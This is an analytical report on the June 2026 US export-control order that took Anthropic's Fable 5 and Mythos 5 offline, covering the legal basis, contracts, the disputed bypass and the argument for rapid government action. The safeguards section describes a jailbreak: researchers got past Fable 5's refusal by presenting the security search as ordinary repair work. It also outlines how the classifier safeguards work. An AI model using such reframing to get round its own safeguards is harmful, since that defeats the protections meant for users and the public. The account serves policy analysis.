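# Fast Government Action and Predictable Rules for Frontier AI Models

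## Frontier models, the businesses built on them, and the ways a government can intervene

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. A government that sees a security danger in such a model may want to restrict it within hours. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 90 minutes to comply with an order against its newest models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Companies that build products on another company's model can spend months making them and depend on contracts with suppliers and customers, so they want to know in advance when a government can issue such an order, what procedure it will follow, and how long the order will last.

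### What counts as a frontier model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier AI companies in the United States at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A law needs a more precise definition, one that a company can apply to its own model, and one common proposal is to count the computation used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and an amendment later added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs.

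Ball and Ramakrishnan think training computation is a poor measure of a model's danger. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's computation threshold. Companies and regulators could also dispute what to count, such as the work lost when a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on characteristics of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

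In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. This measures the danger more directly than a count of computing operations does. But a developer (a company that trains and releases a frontier model) cannot run a classified test by itself, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

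### How a model reaches its users, and who can switch it off

Many people use a frontier model through the developer's own app, often on a subscription. Software companies more often use a programming interface, which lets their programs send text to the model on a server and receive an answer. The developer charges them by the amount of use. Large cloud companies resell the same access. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models under the June order, was available in all three ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's apps, its platform for programmers, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

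Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from metered use and subscriptions in the first half of 2026. Resale through the Amazon and Google clouds brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the company's prospectus.

All of this describes a hosted model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers) stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Each answer is computed on those servers, so the developer can end access for everyone by refusing new requests. Anthropic did this on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check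 nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The shutdown also applied to the resellers. Their customers may have waited longest, because Anthropic gave July 1 as the date for its own products to return but said only that it would restore access through the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People run their copies on their own machines, so the developer can't shut them off. A government can make the developer take down the download page, but existing copies will still work. Their owners can train the model further until its built-in protections stop working, as the Centre for Future Generations points out in *Beyond the binary*. Misuse is also harder to trace, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An order issued after release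 can therefore work for hosted models, but to keep an open-weight model out of circulation, a government has to act before anyone downloads it.

### A chain of contracts

A downstream business is a company whose products or operations run on a model that another company controls. One example is Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada. HSF Kramer reported that Legion sued the US government over the June order, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business.

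Many downstream businesses have customers who build on them in turn. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is one example. Anthropic makes Claude and sets its price, and AWS sells it to companies through a service named Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). AWS and Google's cloud division collect the customers' payments and keep a share, which Long, citing a Reuters calculation, put at about 16 cents on the dollar.

A software firm that uses Amazon Bedrock to put Claude inside its own product has two contracts, one with AWS for the cloud service and one with Anthropic. In the terms that AWS publishes for *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic permits the firm to use its services "to power products and services" for the firm's own customers. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the firm pays the cloud marketplace at Anthropic's rates, and Anthropic disclaims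 responsibility for the cloud platforms.

The last contract is between the software firm and its customers. The software company Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) state that any AI model Hyland provides through Bedrock is subject to AWS's service terms and the model developer's terms. If that model is Claude, a Hyland customer has accepted conditions from both AWS and Anthropic, though its contract is with Hyland.

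The government is not a party to any of these arrangements, and its letter goes only to Anthropic. The software firm's customer notices that a feature has stopped working and complains to the firm, which did not receive the letter and cannot restore the model. The damage depends on what the firm can use instead. In June it was limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. It would be greater if firms had relied on the model for a year.

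Anthropic is also vulnerable. Long reported that most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that similar government actions could recur and damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

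### Safeguards and jailbreaks

As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried in June about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline such requests. It also placed classifiers between the user and the model, which are smaller AI systems that read the exchange and block it when a request or an answer looks harmful. Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days so that its staff could study attacks.

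A classifier can let harmful requests through or refuse harmless ones, such as a programmer's request for help with an ordinary bug. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict enough to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers is then likely to reach only the harmless requests in that margin.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of code. A universal one unlocks a whole class, such as most tasks in a cyberattack. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, and that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow ones. The company has an interest in the second claim, because it makes the June finding look ordinary, but independent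 evidence also supports it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure predates Fable 5 and may not apply to it. Still, a rule that banned every model with a jailbreak would probably leave very few on the market. A more useful measure is capability gain, meaning what a user can do with the jailbreak beyond what other available tools already allow.

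Two public bodies do much of the relevant testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models and their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government and took part in the attacks that Anthropic arranged on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

### From a request to an order

The table lists ways a government can intervene, ordered from mildest to strongest by how much control the developer loses over the sale of its model.

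| Form | Who decides | When | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Officials ask, the developer decides | Any time, usually before release | Yes |
| Voluntary testing | The developer offers the model to evaluators | Mostly before release | Yes |
| Reporting duty | A legislature or regulator | At set dates, or after an incident | No, but it can go on selling the model |
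| Staged release (a small vetted group first, then wider access) | The developer, alone or with officials | At release | Yes, unless a law or order imposes the stages |
| Licence | A government agency | Before release or export | No; without the licence it may not go ahead |
| Emergency order | The executive branch | After release, with immediate effect | No, though it can go to court |

In practice the forms overlap. According to press reports that HSF Kramer collected, the Trump administration made an informal request to OpenAI for a staged release of its model GPT-5.6, beginning with a smaller group of approved organisations. Anthropic had already staged a release on its own initiative in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong cyber abilities, to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government. Executive Order 14409 combines voluntary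 testing with staged release. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and may choose those partners together with officials.

A developer that declines a test breaks no law, but the government's existing powers can pressure it to take part. HSF Kramer's lawyers see significant risk in staying out while the government can impose export controls at the last minute. TechTarget described the review as "voluntary on paper", since companies with federal contracts may have to take part. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, placed the order within a federal approach that has relied largely on voluntary evaluations and on powers that agencies already hold.

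Reporting duties do not restrict the release of a model. SB 1047, for example, would have made developers submit plans for testing for, and preventing, catastrophic harm. A licensing requirement keeps a model off the market until an agency approves it. Under Executive Order 14409, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence for releasing one. However, the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2025 over sales to China. The June order also relied on export-control powers and, according to HSF Kramer, was the first use of them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. A company that receives an emergency order can sue while it complies. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

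### Speed and severity, predictability and leniency

A government measure can be both fast and mild if somebody has built the means to carry it out beforehand. Officials could ask a developer within the hour to block one type of request, or to send such requests to a weaker model, and most users would never notice. A licensing agency, by contrast, can deliberate for months and then keep a model off the market altogether. The June order had such a severe effect because no narrower measure was available. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality that evening. It later trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, but that took more than two weeks of work with the government and others.

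Predictability is the degree to which a company can tell in advance what will trigger a restriction, by what procedure, with what notice and for how long. It is also separate from leniency. A statute that barred every model above a published threshold until a 60-day test was over would be strict, but developers could plan a launch around it. The American arrangement of June 2026 looked lenient because it required no general licence, but it was hard to plan around. The threshold was classified, and HSF Kramer's lawyers warned that requirements sent by letter to single companies are volatile and open to sudden reversal. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

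## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strict classifiers and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

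Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The company also says that the government explicitly approved the release, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said only that officials had not objected in several conversations. Executive Order 14409 was a week old at the time and agencies had not yet built the voluntary review it called for, so the release could not have received formal approval.

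### From the launch to the shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Jassy mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials there sent him to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, but this was mostly left out of the public argument over Fable 5.

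On Friday Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said the first request came around noon and Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes.

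Amodei then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. They had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had proof. They urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with the government on the weakness. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Sources disagree on what the often-repeated figure of 90 minutes from this Friday afternoon measured. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the formal order. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the legal technology company Legion, describes it in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order itself, as do HSF Kramer's lawyers. A senior White House official told Politico that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". The person close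 to Anthropic answered that there was never any begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat. If Amodei joined the first call at about a quarter past one, roughly four hours passed before the letter arrived, which is enough time for hours of talks and a 90-minute ultimatum near the end of them.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted it as requiring Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individually validated licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered the company's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply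 for a licence, but gave no reason for the restriction.

The letter formally required permission rather than imposing a ban, but a company can't apply for individual licences for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic could not check users' nationality either, so it had switched both models off worldwide by 10 pm.

### The return of the two models

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On Monday, June 15, they met government researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but did not reach a deal. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) cites people briefed on the talks, who said the administration still believed users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and gain access to Mythos's stronger cyber abilities.

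Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because the government could read a list of Mythos 5's users but could not do that for a product open to everyone.

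Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available again on July 1 in every country Anthropic serves.

### The two accounts of the bypass

The government's version comes mainly from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks posted an account on X on June 13, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised. He presented it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Anthropic's version comes from its statements of June 12 and June 30 and from people close to the company who spoke to reporters.

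| Point in dispute | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government; people familiar with the government's thinking say other companies also had concerns | Amazon's researchers, whose report Anthropic later reviewed |
| How serious the bypass was | Serious: it opened a way from the consumer model to the cyber abilities of Mythos | Minor: it gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
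| What officials asked for | A fix, or withdrawal of the model | Removal of the models within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| What Anthropic answered | Amodei refused and put the consumer product ahead of safety | The company never refused to resolve the issue |
| Why the order followed | It was a reluctant last resort | It was probably a misunderstanding, and disproportionate |

Anthropic has published more about the bypass than the government has, but its account changed. Its June 12 statement described a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written a proof of concept, which is code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Security teams use such code to confirm that a flaw is real, and an attacker can use it as a starting point. Axios' *Trump's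 Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) had cited people familiar with Amazon's concerns as saying that proofs of concept were the central issue. Anthropic's first statement therefore left out what seems to have been Amazon's main concern.

The company replied that the code was unremarkable. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one proof of concept. If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that other models could not provide.

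They do not show how far the technique could go, because the researchers had tried it on easy flaws, which weak and strong models will both find. The government feared that it would also work on hard flaws, where Mythos is better than the other models. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that its safeguards still blocked the core harmful tasks. That would answer the government's fear, but the evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing.

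### What outsiders said

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. She wrote about it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, they presented the task as ordinary repair work, and after several more manual steps they had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris refused to call this a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

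She knows the subject well, but Anthropic chose her as a reader. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she helped renegotiate international export rules that had accidentally covered defensive security work. She wrote in her post that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Later events only half confirmed this. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost completely, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the kind of drawback she had expected.

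Security leaders took a similar position in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The letter had 126 signatories when SC Media reported on it, including a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA. They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could turn to Chinese models only months behind. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. The letter is weak evidence about what this particular bypass could do, though it is good evidence of what defenders lose when a model is taken offline.

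Two critics also pointed out that the letter was inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the export controls, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and now played down its offensive abilities. Zack Korman, the co-founder of an AI security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself. Anthropic's position has a similar tension. In the post announcing Fable 5's return, the company wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic can hold this view and still defend Fable 5's release, because a very dangerous model may have good safeguards, but the case for Fable 5 then depended entirely on those safeguards.

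Anthropic says the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, tried the safeguards from before and after the June change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said that of the original safeguards, it is the strongest technical point against the order. But the statement comes from Anthropic and includes no details of what CAISI tested or when. The finding is also compatible with the administration's position, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one gap that officials find unacceptable.

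The charge that Anthropic refused to help depends partly on timing. Nobody disputes that Fable 5 was still running when the letter arrived. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue", and Amodei's reported arguments on the calls fit that description. Yet Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce the new classifier, so on June 12 the only part of "fix it or withdraw it" that it could do right away was withdraw the model.

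### A second possible reason

An earlier dispute over which organisations could use Mythos may explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain it, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to vetted organisations. Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The White House told Axios that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with such controls over this kind of access to Mythos.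 A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, and that no threat was needed.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

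This version fits the letter better than the public one. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and Lutnick's letters of June 26 and June 30 both refer to "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it. But if this was the reason, officials apparently did not tell the company, which argued with them about a jailbreak that Friday afternoon.

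Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, did not clear this up when members of Congress questioned him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the part of the department that does assessments, which according to Anthropic thought highly of the safeguards.

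### The legal basis, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military ends. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies it through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Lutnick relied on one provision from each:

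1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, China and Russia among them.

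BIS gives this notice in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. BIS does not have to publish a draft and collect comments first, as it usually would for a new rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that BIS does not need their formal sign-off for a letter, and that no interagency review took place in this case. Four House members, two from each party, had already questioned whether that was lawful. In a June 18 letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published (2026), they cited another part of section 4817, which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology as "emerging".

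The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If the models were controlled technology, giving access to a French engineer working at Anthropic's San Francisco offices on a work visa would be an export to France.

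All of this assumes that using a hosted model is an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might be controlling. The first is the model's weights, or parameters. They are the technology itself, so they fit the rules well, but they never leave the servers, and controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but almost none of its customers. The second is the content of particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that could not justify blocking a Canadian lawyer's question about a contract, and Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying which controlled items their answers might help to build. The third is access to the running model, which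 the letter restricts and where the law is least clear.

There are substantial objections to treating access as an export. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, and Mayer Brown's lawyers say the industry has relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would hardly have needed the bill if BIS already had that power, although a court might give little weight to a bill that only one chamber had passed.

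Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* looked at how the regulations use the word "release". A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives text, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The government's best answer may be distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Some of the technology does escape that way, and Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make that version a controlled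 release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

Even a court that accepted that access counts as an export would have to consider how broad the order was. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown's lawyers grant that the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on such grounds. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones. That argument would depend on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

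Lawyers have assessed the order's legal basis differently. Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible", but he was writing on June 15, before the letter was public, and had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government did not release the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and, according to the Harvard essay, published it on June 16.

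Legion filed a court challenge to the order on June 23. The company dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS can therefore send another letter on the same theory, and a company that receives one has no precedent to rely on.

### The terms on which the controls ended

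Lutnick's letter of June 30 has not been published in full, but Reuters saw it. According to DW's summary of the Reuters report, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commitment on future models goes well beyond the bypass that started the dispute. Reuters also quoted the letter as saying that the department may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition could cover almost anything. On June 26, Lutnick had similarly reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

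Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. When a new model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and staff to help them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, though at least some are now backed by the threat of a new licence requirement.

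The June 30 withdrawal covered both models, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick stated that exporting the models no longer required a licence. On June 30, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) lists restricting Mythos 5 to approved American organisations among the terms of the agreement.

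The settlement also included no nationality check. The order had barred foreigners, but Fable 5 returned to foreigners everywhere with a better classifier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how the changes met the department's concern about foreign access. The most likely explanation is that nationality was never the main concern with Fable 5. Export law is about foreigners, so an official who wants to stop a model quickly and can use only export law will write an order about foreigners.

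Much of the basis for the order never became public. The government did not disclose a specific threat, and the NSA's check of Amazon's findings is known only through an anonymous official. The government also published no criteria that other developers could use to judge when a bypass is serious enough for an order. BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it settled this one in private, as the Atlantic Council's analysis points out. In their June 18 letter, the four House members asked for most of the missing facts: the technical evaluations, the date of the first warning to Anthropic, whether other models had the same abilities, the conditions for lifting the order and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to hear classified material behind closed doors. Kessler's testimony three weeks after that deadline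 settled only the question of interagency review.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting and the question of motive

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, when the letter came. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied the label to an American business.

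The supply-chain risk designation rests on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, though the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had passed over less intrusive measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with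 the company it called a danger, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. A Pentagon official said afterwards that the department still regarded Anthropic as a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

Because of this history, some observers suspected in June that the export order continued the feud. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Several officials talked to reporters more about the company's manner than about its model. One source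 familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the problem might come down to an "attitude fix".

Another reason to doubt the order was that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Nolan (2026) reports an official's response in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*: no other model on the market had passed the level of Mythos. Anthropic supports this claim by describing Mythos 5 as better than every other model at this work. The company's argument that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results concerns the bypass, not whether other models match Mythos.

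Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports them. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. The NSA's concern about who was using Mythos predates Amazon's report. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department dropped the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon kept its designation even after losing in court. Judge Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon, so it has no direct bearing on Lutnick's reasons. Hostility may have made officials quicker to use the harshest tool, but a sincere security concern seems to better explain the order as a whole. A published statement of reasons would have let outsiders test this explanation.

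## Why a government may have to act within hours or days

Whatever moved officials in June, a government could have good grounds for wanting the power to restrict a frontier model within hours. The argument for such a power has five premises:

1. New models can gain dangerous abilities abruptly, so nobody can write a rule for each ability in advance.
2. Harm can begin soon after release and spread faster than defenders can repair their systems.
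3. Some harm cannot be undone, so punishing or compensating afterwards is not enough.
4. The developer may lack the information or the incentive to stop.
5. Ordinary rule-making takes too long.

The argument depends on all five. For example, if developers always noticed a danger and withdrew the model themselves, a government order would add nothing, however quickly the harm came. The evidence from 2026 is strong that abilities can appear suddenly, but weaker on how soon harm follows a release.

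### Abilities that appear between one model and the next

The clearest case of a sudden ability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash a machine or take it over. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded in 181 attempts and gained partial control in 29 others.

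In a broader test, the researchers ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The model also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and the thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

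Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In March the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Within a month, a regulator who relied on that statement would have had outdated information.

Gradual progress can produce a jump like this, because an exploit usually takes several steps and failing at any one of them ruins the attempt. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish the attack less than once in a hundred tries, but at 90% per step it will finish about one time in three. Someone who counts only finished exploits will see almost no sign of progress until the model is close to completing them regularly.

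These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company benefits from a reputation for powerful models. Outsiders could check few of the findings in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. But there is independent support from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in ability AISI has seen.

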